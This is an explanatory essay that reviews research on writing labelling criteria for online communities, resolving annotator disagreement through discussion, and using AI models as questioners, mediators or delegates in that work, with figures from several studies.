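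The annotators' agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa. Their scores were on average 0.248 higher than those of crowd workers who had labelled a similar amount of data without discussion. The difference was largest for curiosity, where the crowd workers scored 0.19 and the annotators 0.63. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from revising the definitions, because the annotators also had interviews, training and weekly feedback. In two earlier pilot studies with crowd workers, better definitions raised the range of scores from 0.09–0.25 to 0.12–0.43.

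As Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge, high agreement doesn't mean that the labels are good. In the demographic survey, no annotator identified as politically centrist or right of centre, which matters when labelling a quality like moral outrage. The annotators also struggled with comments about Canadian politics, so the researchers removed comments containing "Trudeau" or "Canada" from later batches. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it left the data with fewer examples of the cases that had caused difficulty.

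### Criteria that other people can apply

A community that can't judge every item may want to write criteria for others to use. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, researchers held hour-long workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK and with nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both states in southern India. Participants considered real and AI-generated pictures of objects from their own culture, with spoken descriptions for those who couldn't see them. They said whether each picture could represent the object to the public and why, then listed the criteria that mattered most.

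The researchers turned the answers into yes-or-no criteria for each object. For example, a guide cane must be a long stick with white sections, a tip and no curved handle, and it mustn't look like a wooden walking stick or a striped candy cane. A picture has to meet every criterion to pass. They also recorded the reasons behind the criteria. Participants wanted a cane that a blind person could use and that nobody would confuse with something used mainly by sighted people. Those reasons could help someone judge a new design that the criteria don't cover.

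Participants disagreed about canes with red reflective tape, so the researchers left tape out of the criteria. This omission favours the people who accepted the tape, because a picture of a cane with tape will pass if it meets the other criteria. Such omissions could matter, since participants disagreed on a third of the pictures overall. The finished criteria matched the majority's view of more than 80% of the workshop pictures, though the researchers had used the same judgements to write the criteria.

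For comparison, the researchers asked the AI model GPT-4o to write its own criteria. One of its criteria for a braille notetaker was a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its criteria for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, were much closer to the participants'. Asking a few members to correct an AI's draft could therefore quickly show whether a community needs a longer workshop.

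GPT-4o also applied the participants' criteria to 50 new pictures of each object and agreed with a researcher's verdicts 78% to 88% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence that the model can replace a person, because the researcher rejected most of the pictures. For five of the six objects, rejecting every picture would have matched the researcher at least as often.

The model agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille dots formed a valid pattern. The researchers recommend revising criteria to make them easier for an AI model to apply. Clearer wording may help, but dropping the braille criterion because a model can't check it would change the norm to suit the model.

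### Using AI disagreement to find gaps

AI models can also help find cases that a definition doesn't settle. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, studied a codebook, or set of label definitions and examples, for 29 things that mathematics tutors do. Two education experts had revised it from January to July 2026. The researchers had six AI models use the January version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors, then looked for remarks on which the models disagreed.

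They measured disagreement on each remark with the formula −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ 6, where *p* is the share of the six models that chose a given label. The result is 0 if all six agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. An even split between two labels gives 0.39, and an even split among three gives 0.61.

The researchers then tried several ways of using these cases to revise the codebook. To test each version, the six models used it to label 4,032 other remarks, and the researchers compared the results with labels the two experts had agreed on:

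| How the codebook was revised | Accuracy | Average time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| No revision (January version) | 53.4% | None |
| An AI model revised it alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edited an AI model's revisions | 52.0–53.7% | 53 minutes |
| Experts answered an AI model's questions, and it made the revisions | 55.2–60.5% | 179 minutes |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons, and an AI model made the revisions | 64.9% | 169 minutes |
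| Experts revised it themselves over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours, including other project work |

The AI model did not improve when it revised the codebook on its own, probably because disagreement shows that a boundary is unclear but not where the experts want it. Experts' edits to the AI's proposals helped little. Experts contributed most when they judged particular remarks and explained why, much as the Dutch editors had done with articles.

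These results don't mean that three hours of work can replace six months, because the same two experts took part in the short sessions after finishing the long revision and could draw on what they had learned from it. The test also measured how well AI models could follow each codebook, and people might find the experts' version clearer. The study covered only one project, and it's unclear whether a community with deeper disagreements would get similar results.

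A community that used this method would still need to check some randomly chosen items, because AI models can all make the same mistake, just as human annotators can.

He and colleagues worry that faster revision leaves experts less time to learn from the data. For raising important distinctions they hadn't considered, the two experts gave the question-answering method 7 out of 7 and labelling with reasons 5.5. A group still working out its norm might therefore start with questions, then label disputed cases once its members know what they want the definition to do.

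## Running the discussion: what experiments with annotators found

People who share a definition will still label some items differently. How much a discussion can help depends largely on why they differ:

| Cause | Example from the cycling forum | What discussion can do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A member overlooks the word "not" | Correct it, though a second look is often enough |
| Missing context | "Nice one, genius" could be an insult or a joke between friends | Settle it if somebody knows the two people |
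| A vague definition | A shop owner answers a question and mentions the shop | Produce a clearer rule, if members can agree on one |
| Conflicting evidence | A comment praises a rider and then mocks the bike | Point out details some members missed, though they may still weigh them differently |
| Differing values | Some members want blunt advice, while others want newcomers to feel welcome | Explain the disagreement and perhaps find a compromise |

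Careless mistakes can lower agreement between annotators. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes the labelling of political text in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 to 0.60 over successive batches, partly because some annotators had begun to label without much thought. Shorter sessions might prevent that. But pairs of annotators also split between "negative" and "neutral" 1,448 times, largely because people writing about politics in Setswana often criticise indirectly. Those disagreements are worth discussing because the annotators need a rule for indirect criticism.

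A vague definition can also leave annotators with different thresholds for applying a label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The team settled its disagreements over several rounds of discussion and revised its guidelines. Such a process can bring annotators to the same threshold, but it doesn't show that the experienced annotators' threshold was right.

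Differing values are the hardest cause of disagreement to remove. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) notes that the same comment may be harmless or toxic depending on a reader's social position, experience and standards. Discussion may leave all of these unchanged.

### Measuring a split

Researchers often measure how divided people are with entropy. For a yes-or-no label, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

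where p is the share of annotators who said yes. This is the two-label version of the formula that He and colleagues used for six AI models. It gives 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly.

If five annotators split three to two, p is 0.6. The first term is about 0.44 and the second about 0.53, so the entropy is 0.97. If they split four to one, the terms are about 0.26 and 0.46, so the entropy is 0.72. One dissenter in five therefore produces almost three quarters of the maximum score. The score is the same whether that dissenter pressed the wrong button or knew something the others didn't.

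### Three annotators and one dissenter

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested which disputes people can settle by talking. They recruited 316 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each person one of two tasks. Some annotators decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. Others decided whether a sentence expressed a particular relation between a person and a place, such as Nicolas Sarkozy having lived in France. The relation task had official guidelines, and 25 of its 40 sentences had a known correct answer.

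The experiment had four stages, which began an hour apart:

1. Annotators labelled ten items alone, highlighted their evidence and predicted whether other people would disagree.
2. Software put them into groups of three with exactly one dissenter on each disputed item, and each member wrote at least one comment in a group chat.
3. Members wrote at least one more comment. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable".
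4. Members saw each other's final answers and explained why they thought the dispute had or hadn't ended.

Everyone used an invented name, such as "Joyful Joliot". Annotators with few disputes received extra items to label, so nobody could finish early by guessing what the others would say. The payments, however, gave annotators some reason to agree. They could earn $6 for completing all four stages, plus 50 cents for each dispute in which the whole group chose the correct answer.

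Annotators disagreed more on the sarcasm task, with an average entropy of 0.85 compared with 0.61 for the relation task. The researchers took this as confirmation that sarcasm is more subjective, but they had picked only reviews on which earlier annotators had split three to two, so the difference may partly reflect that choice.

Annotators also gave different causes for disagreement in the two tasks. Before the discussion, 49% of annotators in the relation task expected missing context to be a cause, compared with 4% in the sarcasm task. For conflicting evidence, the figures were 18% and 43%. After the discussion, 28% in the relation task and 43% in the sarcasm task blamed a vague definition. People may not realise they are using different definitions until they hear each other's reasons.

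### Which disputes ended in agreement

The researchers analysed 308 groups and counted a dispute as resolved only if every member ended up with the same one of the two labels. They don't report what share of disputes were resolved, but one of their tests gives a lower bound for the 136 groups that began split two to one. About half of these groups settled on the original majority's label. The published test statistic is consistent with either 63 or 73 groups doing so, which means at least 46% reached agreement. The rest either adopted the dissenter's label or stayed divided, and the researchers don't report how many did each.

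Schaekermann and colleagues then used a statistical model to find what made agreement more or less likely. When everyone in a group blamed the disagreement on a vague definition, the odds of agreement were less than a quarter of those in a group where nobody did. The odds were similarly low when everyone blamed conflicting evidence. When everyone considered the item a matter of personal taste, the odds were about a ninth of those in a group where nobody did. These results fit the idea that discussion corrects oversights more easily than it resolves differences in standards. But annotators named the causes after the discussion, and some may have called an item subjective because they had just failed to agree on it.

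The type of task made no significant difference once the model included these causes. So a community can't assume that its factual questions will be easier to settle than its questions about norms. One annotator said referring to the definition of "lived in" made the answer clear, and a forum with an equally clear rule might settle many disputes the same way.

Surprisingly, groups whose members contributed more equally were less likely to agree. The researchers measured equality by dividing the least active member's word count by the most active member's. Under their model, if a group with a ratio of 0.2 had a 60% chance of agreeing, an otherwise identical group with a ratio of 0.8 would have about a 38% chance.

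It is unclear whether unequal contributions lead to agreement or result from it. They could result from it because a member who accepts the first good argument has little left to write, while members who hold out keep explaining themselves. Talkative members may instead have worn the others down, but if that were the main explanation, the unequal groups should have been wrong more often. Among resolved disputes with a known answer, they were right more often. A moderator still has good reason to invite quiet members to speak, because they may know something relevant, but shouldn't expect this to bring the group closer to agreement.

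### How much accuracy improved

On the 25 sentences with known answers, annotators who had discussed their labels had significantly higher F1 scores than annotators who had not yet discussed theirs. The researchers plotted the scores but did not give exact figures.

The researchers also tested whether annotators would improve by reconsidering their labels without discussion. In one comparison, 26 annotators saw who had disagreed with them and could change their labels but not discuss them. In another, 24 annotators reconsidered without any information about the others. Neither group improved detectably, and both did worse than the annotators who had talked. This is the best evidence in the experiment that exchanging reasons caused the improvement, although both comparison groups were small.

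The improvement looks much smaller in a later analysis of the same data. As a benchmark for a chatbot that questions annotators about their labels, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, calculated that accuracy on 21 relation sentences rose only from 47.16% before discussion to 48.86% afterwards. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the later figures include labels that had too little disagreement to need a discussion and so had little chance to change. A forum that discussed only a few items would see a similarly small effect on its whole dataset, even if those discussions went well.

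The reanalysis also showed that about 95% of the wrong labels before discussion marked a sentence as expressing a relation when it didn't. Discussion barely reduced these errors, from 50.45% of all labels to 49.55%. Annotators had probably relied on what seemed likely instead of on the text. They shared this error, so neither a small group nor a majority vote was likely to correct it.

Across the whole relation task, 7.6% of labels switched from one category to the other. If labels on the 21 sentences switched at the same rate, about 60% of those switches corrected a wrong label and the rest made a correct label wrong. In the sarcasm task, 11.4% of labels switched. In each task, annotators changed only about 3% of labels to "irresolvable". The share of labels that annotators felt "very sure" about rose only from 65.7% to 66.4%, so discussion didn't leave them much more confident than their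 accuracy justified.

This reanalysis is the closest thing to a recent retest, but it used the original conversations. Repeating the experiment with new groups would be worthwhile but harder than in 2018, because participants can now ask a chatbot for the answer. Khadar and colleagues disqualified anyone they caught doing this in their study.

### Written arguments

Annotators can exchange reasons without being online at the same time. In *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), annotators labeled a sentence, wrote a justification, and then read one argument for the opposite label before making a final choice. The study used difficult sentences about where people had lived, and the later experiments reused many of them.

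Annotators had to decide whether a sentence implied that Bush had lived in the United States. In it, the writer complained that Bush and "his secretary of state" showed little interest in compromise. The guidelines said that national officials live in the country they serve. One annotator argued that a man with a secretary of state must be the president, so the rule applied. Another wrote only "He was president", which was true, but didn't cite anything in the sentence to support it.

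Annotators who only labelled the sentences were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for those who went through all three steps. More than half of this gain came before they read anyone else's argument, as annotators who had to justify their answers were already right 66% of the time on their first answers. This may be because they expected to have to explain each answer, or because less careful people had dropped out. Either way, asking members for a one-line reason is an easy first step for a community, because nobody has to be available for a discussion.

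Reading an opposing argument could also lead annotators to give up a correct answer. In an early version, almost as many did so after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer after reading a good one. When the researchers wrote the arguments, annotators changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other annotators, but the share of changes that led to the right answer did not differ detectably. Better writing seems to have made the arguments more persuasive without making readers better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

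Drapeau and colleagues therefore tried selecting annotators whose justifications scored at a high reading level on a standard formula based on sentence and word length. After reading opposing arguments, this group's accuracy rose from 63% to 78%. For the same budget, the full method with selected annotators reached 84%, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote and 64% for a vote weighted by estimated reliability. A community should be wary of this filter because it would exclude members who write simply or in a second language. It may also be unreliable, since a later team found in pilot tests that it shrank the pool of annotators without improving their work.

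### What live discussion added

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) paired annotators who had chosen different labels and let them argue in a live chat. After each chat, an annotator could meet another opponent. A minority view could spread this way, because someone who had been persuaded could go on to debate people from the former majority.

The researchers first trained all the annotators, who had to pass a quiz on the rules and practise picking out good justifications. Each rule had a short name so that annotators could refer to it quickly. For example, one annotator wrote that Louisiana isn't a country, "therefore NonCountry applies".

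The team compared live chats with its own version of the 2016 method on 23 difficult sentences. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 annotators who chatted and by 6.8 points among the 12 who read a single written argument. The smaller gain is close to that in the original study, where reading an opposing argument raised accuracy from 66% to 71%.

People in a chat can ask about each other's reasoning, whereas someone writing an argument in advance has to guess why the reader is wrong. Among chats that ended with the right answer, someone asked the other person to explain a point in a quarter, gave a direct reason why the other's answer was wrong in 42%, and answered the other's explanation with a counterargument in 34%. Most annotators who changed their minds did so because an argument had convinced them, but 18% of the changes came from learning something about the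 rules.

This advantage should grow with the number of possible labels, because a written argument may have to rule out every alternative, while someone in a chat only has to answer the option their partner chose. The researchers tested this with word puzzles based on the board game Codenames. In one example, players had to choose which of "business", "card" and "knot" was related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", because "business" is related to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed. The real puzzles had seven to ten options, and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

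The puzzle result is less impressive than it looks, because only 12 people took part and no comparison group solved the puzzles twice without a discussion. The researchers had also written each puzzle to have one best answer that anyone could recognise once they saw the reason for it, and few questions about a forum's norms have such an answer.

Live discussion also took much more working time, averaging 225 seconds for each sentence discussed, compared with about 14 seconds to read a written argument and reconsider. Chen and colleagues recommend saving live discussion for difficult items, important decisions and test sets that need to be as accurate as possible. Annotators did slightly better on new sentences after chatting, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant, so a group can't count on a few discussions to make its later labels more accurate.

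### Separating unclear items from disputed ones

A label alone doesn't show whether a member was unsure or confidently disagreed with everyone else. Wikibench let editors flag low confidence for this reason. In *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), annotators marked a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point.

Suppose two annotators rate comments on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very toxic), each giving the range of ratings they would accept. For one comment, they give 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9. Both are fairly certain, but they disagree. For another, they give 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.9. Both are unsure, but their ranges mostly overlap.

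Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges, which is 0.2 for the first comment and 0.6 for the second. To measure disagreement, the researchers calculate the fraction of each annotator's range that the other's range covers. They subtract the width of the other's range, because wide ranges overlap more by chance. They average the results and reverse the sign, so higher scores mean more disagreement. The ranges for the first comment don't overlap, so its score is −(0 − 0.2), or 0.2. For the second, each range covers 0.5 of the other's 0.6, or 83%, so the score is −(0.83 − 0.6), or about −0.23.

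Ambiguous and disputed items need different remedies. For ambiguous items, the researchers added context, such as the comment that someone was replying to. For disputed items, small groups discussed their ratings and wrote a guideline to prevent similar disputes. New annotators then rated the items with either the context or the guidelines. One task was to rate the toxicity of Wikipedia editors' comments, and the other was to rate the similarity of two words.

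On the most ambiguous tenth of the items, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for toxicity and 21.4% for words. On the most disputed tenth, guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for toxicity and 22.2% for words. Each task had only 50 items, so each of these results comes from five items. The researchers also picked the items with the most extreme first ratings, and a second set of ratings would probably have been less extreme anyway. But that can't fully explain the reductions, because guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity on the items where context did.

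The remedies worked less well when the researchers applied them to every item. Context still reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2% to 4%, though the rise may have been due to chance. Perhaps some annotators who had been unsure now understood the comment and disagreed about it. Guidelines had no significant effect overall. One was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", which helps with few comments. Another was that condescending statements were likely to be toxic, but people may disagree about what is condescending.

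The annotators who used these guidelines had not taken part in the discussions, so the experiment tested whether a written rule could convey the results of a discussion to other people. This matters to any forum that can't involve all its members. The 11.2% reduction for toxicity suggests that a one-sentence rule conveys some of what was said but loses a lot.

A forum could apply the same idea without special software. If members say they are unsure about a comment, someone should first look up the rest of the conversation. If they are sure but disagree, they should discuss it.

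### Agreement under pressure

People in a group can come to agree without persuading each other. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the actors about a third of the time, even though the right answer was obvious. They conformed much less when one other person gave the correct answer.

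Researchers can isolate this kind of influence by showing people numbers without arguments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), people read a story from a Reddit forum about everyday moral conflicts and judged who was in the wrong. Before they could change their answer, some learned how many forum members agreed with them, how certain each side was, or both, while others saw neither figure. As the title indicates, both kinds of information affected people's judgments. A running vote count above a discussion could therefore influence members before they read any arguments.

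Members may also choose different labels when others are watching. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes annotators who labelled sentences for hostility towards autistic people. Half of them called certain sentences ableist but not anti-autistic when working alone, but as a group they labelled the same sentences explicitly anti-autistic. In the group, they were also less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. They may have learned from each other, or some may have worried about seeming to excuse prejudice. Asking them again in private would have helped distinguish these explanations.

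Status influences decisions even among experts. For *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) first recorded a meeting where three sleep technologists discussed data they had classified differently. The most dominant speakers and those who seemed most expert sometimes swayed the decision. Jokes about people's grading styles also distracted the group. For the main study, with 36 experts, the researchers moved the discussion online and hid everyone's name and background.

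Another problem is group polarisation, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already leaned. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie organised separate discussions of climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions among residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were generally more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even when people gave their views privately. Members of each group also agreed more with each other than before.

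A panel of a forum's strictest moderators could become stricter in the same way, because its members would mostly hear arguments for removing comments. But deliberative polls, which mix people with different views and give them balanced information and a discussion moderator, haven't shown a consistent shift towards extremes.

The rules of a discussion also affect its outcome. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier research on juries, in which requiring unanimity led to more conflict, more changes of mind and more confidence in the verdict. They also cite a finding that time limits reduce the number of arguments and tend to polarise discussions. A forum that gives its members ten minutes to reach a unanimous decision may therefore be confident in an answer based on few arguments.

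The researchers concluded that their experiment had discouraged groupthink, or going along with the majority to avoid conflict, because the majority's label won only about half the time. This is weak evidence because the other half includes groups that stayed divided, so dissenters may have often resisted the majority but rarely persuaded it. A better test would take cases where one person is right and the other two disagree, and compare how often each side persuades the other.

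*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) describes mixed findings on how social influence affects the accuracy of human crowds. Mixed findings are what one would expect if discussion spreads both knowledge and mistakes.

### Reducing the pressure

Collecting everyone's label and reason before anyone speaks makes a dissenter harder to overlook, though members can still conform later. It also lets organisers put someone from each side in every discussion, as the 2018 experiment did.

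Pseudonyms reduce the influence of status while letting members follow who said what, but they also hide relevant experience. If a dispute is about a phrase in a dialect, members may want to know who speaks that dialect. Instead of identifying themselves, a speaker can explain the phrase and give other examples of its use, which the group can check without knowing who wrote the explanation. In a small forum, people may recognise each other's writing anyway, so at least the final labels should be private.

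Having several groups discuss the same item separately shows how much the label depends on who is in the group. Suppose 60% of a forum's members think a comment breaks the rules, and every randomly chosen group of three adopts its initial majority's view. A group would then choose "violation" about 65% of the time, and three groups would all agree only about 32% of the time. A forum that relied on one group would not see how easily the label could have been different. If discussion helps people find a reason that most members accept, separate groups should agree more often than this.

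Organisers should also avoid rewarding agreement. They can accept "we still disagree" as a result and give another task to those who agree quickly. Otherwise, a tired member may give in just to go home.

### When people leave

When a group's only dissenter drops out, the group can appear to agree, but it would be a mistake to count the disagreement as resolved because nobody has been persuaded. In the 2018 experiment, 78.2% of participants completed all four stages, while 13.2% left after the first. The researchers excluded 110 of 418 groups because they had at most one member left or had lost their only dissenter.

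Another 102 groups lost one member of the majority and continued with one person on each side. They were more likely to agree than full groups, but only two people had to end up with the same label. This doesn't mean that pairs are generally better, since a third person may bring up a reason that the other two hadn't thought of.

The 2019 live chats had less trouble with dropout, partly because software paired people as they became available. Only three annotators left after passing the entry quiz, but pass rates were between 43% and 64%. The results therefore describe people who had shown they could follow the rules. A forum that required a similar quiz would have better-prepared participants, but it could exclude people who find the rules confusing and whose objections might help explain why.

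Volunteers can leave at any time, and dissenters may be the first to go if the discussion is unpleasant. Organisers can record each person's first label, report how many people on each side left, and mark an item as unresolved if its only dissenter has left. They can also let people reply over several days, which loses some of the quick exchange of a live chat but allows people with jobs or in other time zones to take part.

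### Assessing a discussion about norms

All the accuracy figures above come from tasks with an answer key. The 2018 researchers could measure accuracy for the relation task but not for sarcasm, and most disputes over a community's norms have no answer key. A forum can include a few items with known answers, such as comments that its written rules clearly forbid, but a group that handles these well may still do badly when the rules are unclear.

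Agreement can rise simply because people have seen the answers. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 annotators in training labelled messages from discussions of chess puzzles. On average, they matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time at first, and 92.3% after seeing those labels and revising their own. According to the paper, the second figure doesn't measure independent agreement. Agreement among community members who relabel an item after hearing the others' views isn't independent either.

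Comparing separate groups is more informative. Suppose two groups discuss the same 50 disputed comments, and their majority labels match on 30 before discussion. If they match on 42 afterwards, the members have probably found reasons that appeal to people across the forum. If each group becomes nearly unanimous but the two still match on only 30, discussion has mostly made members agree with whoever happened to be in their group, as it did in the two Colorado cities. The 42 matches could still come from a mistake or prejudice that both groups share.

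Organisers can also ask members to relabel some comments privately a few weeks later. Someone who was persuaded should usually give the same answer again, while someone who gave in to pressure may return to their original label. Organisers can test the group's written reasons with new, similar comments. If members who have read the reasons but not the group's labels can predict how the group will judge these comments, the reasons are clear enough for others to use.

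Discussion can be useful even when nobody changes a label. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), students labelled pictures of skin lesions and discussed where their labels differed. Most said this helped them understand why others had chosen different labels, although they had mixed opinions on whether disagreement was a problem to fix. A forum could check for this understanding by asking each side to summarise the other's argument and to judge whether the summary of its own is fair.

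## Using AI models as discussion partners or delegates

Khadar and colleagues note that people in the 2018 experiment spent up to four hours labelling and discussing ten items. A forum with hundreds of disputed comments can't ask that of its volunteers. An AI model is available at any hour and can hold many conversations at once, so researchers have tried models in four roles:

| Role | What the model does | What people still do |
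|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Asks one person to defend a label | Choose the label |
| Mediator | Drafts a statement that a group might accept | Write opinions, criticise the draft and vote |
| Delegate | Argues on a member's behalf | Answer an interview beforehand |
| First-draft labeller | Proposes a label | Accept or correct it |

### A questioner

Khadar and colleagues used Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku model to build a chatbot that questions people in the style of Socrates. They tried it with 133 Americans, who each labelled two items from the 2018 experiment, one for sarcasm and one for a relation such as "lived in". Participants then defended each label to the chatbot in at least two messages and could change it afterwards. The chatbot was told to ask for evidence and not to use outside knowledge. When one participant called a review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First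 Sip? Not", the chatbot asked whether a plainer title would have changed the label. The participant said it would, which showed that the label depended on the wordplay.

On the relation sentences with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.52% to 64.79%, compared with a final accuracy of 48.86% in the 2018 human discussions. For sarcasm, which has no answer key, there was no significant difference in how often people changed their labels.

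The study compares its results with published data from earlier workers rather than with a new group that discussed the same items. This comparison favors the chatbot because people in both studies did worst on sentences that don't express the relation, and these made up 74% of the 2018 labels but only 63% of the new ones. With the new mix of sentences, the 2018 annotators would have scored about 54% before discussion and 55% after it. The two groups would then have had about the same accuracy before discussion, and the final gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to about nine. The new accuracy figures also come from only 71 labels, so the improvement amounts to eight more correct answers.

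Some of those eight may have come from a mistake by the chatbot, which sometimes told participants that a sentence had to state the relation outright, although a clear implication was enough. That pushed people towards "not expressed", an answer that would have scored 63% if given every time. But participants didn't switch indiscriminately, since wrong "expressed" labels fell from 25 to 16 while wrong "not expressed" labels rose only from eight to nine.

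Participants also became more confident, feeling "very sure" about 85% of labels across both tasks, up from 58%. That rise is hard to justify when about a third of the checkable labels were still wrong. The chatbot's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and one participant compared it to "an echo chamber".

The study had no group that wrote down reasons without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much the chatbot's questions added. In the 2016 experiment, more than half of the gain came when participants wrote down their reasons. The chatbot made scheduling easier because nobody had to wait for a partner, but it did not save much working time. Participants spent almost eight minutes on each item, including the first label, compared with 3 minutes 45 seconds of discussion per sentence in the 2019 live chats.

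A private conversation with a model produces one person's more carefully considered label, and the group still has to vote or talk to reach a shared answer. A member who mistakes a friendly greeting for an insult may defend that reading well to a chatbot that doesn't know the greeting either. Khadar and colleagues accept that people may miss less common perspectives this way and recommend combining the chatbot with human discussion. A forum could have members talk to the chatbot beforehand, so that they arrive with their reasons written down.

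They also warn against sending only dissenters to the chatbot. People with unusual views would then do extra work for the same pay, and a model that leans towards majority opinion would be questioning them.

### A mediator

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. A typical round took about 15 minutes:

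1. Around five people privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed participants the leading drafts, which they ranked themselves.
4. Participants privately criticised the winner. The system drafted revisions, and they voted again.

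To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one participant acted as mediator. The other participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but the ratings for how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions didn't differ significantly.

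People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group on one side minus the share on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change. This suggests that the drafting and criticism mattered. But the people in these comparison groups couldn't reply to each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the mediator works better than a conversation.

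Dissenters clearly affected the wording. They made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, the majority gained supporters more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

For a forum, such a system would be more useful for writing rules than for labelling comments. It might propose, for example, that members "may mention their business when this helps answer a question, but should not promote it". Everyone in the cycling forum could accept this rule and still disagree about whether it allows a repair-shop owner to answer a question and then offer to fix the brakes. Each member should test the rule on several comments before the forum adopts it.

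Critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A commentary in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation. The Habermas Machine leaves little room for these relationships because participants never speak to each other. Tessler and colleagues respond to the objection about consensus by saying that a group statement can also record disagreement. That would suit a forum, provided its members can vote for "we disagree about this" as easily as for a compromise.

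*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. The participants hadn't seen what an AI mediator could produce, so experience might change their minds, but organizers would first have to persuade them to try it.

In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss weaknesses in the predicted vote. The model may wrongly predict the rankings of people who write in non-standard English, which would distort their influence before anyone sees a draft. Participants could also exaggerate their opinions to shift the statement toward their views. The paper suggests showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them. For a thousand participants, it proposes a hundred tables of ten, with the machine looking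 for common ground at each table and then between tables. Participants could check the statement at every level, but this arrangement still needs testing.

### A delegate

Even with an AI mediator, everyone has to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies the human attention this takes as the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people.

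Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested the idea with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On the topic of privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. Each participant tried three procedures in random order:

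- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents that played invented people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an AI agent interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a debate.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Their average ratings out of ten were 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the questionnaire participants filled in after each procedure, but the same calculation on their side-by-side comparison of all three gives about 58%.

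In this study, "direct discussion" meant arguing with AI models, so the study doesn't show how delegates compare with a meeting of people. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer delegates or a discussion with other people, but none of them had tried a discussion with other people in the study.

The researchers also ran 5,947 debates in which AI played both the people and their delegates. They randomly varied the delegates' instructions and measured influence by how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, and subtracting that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

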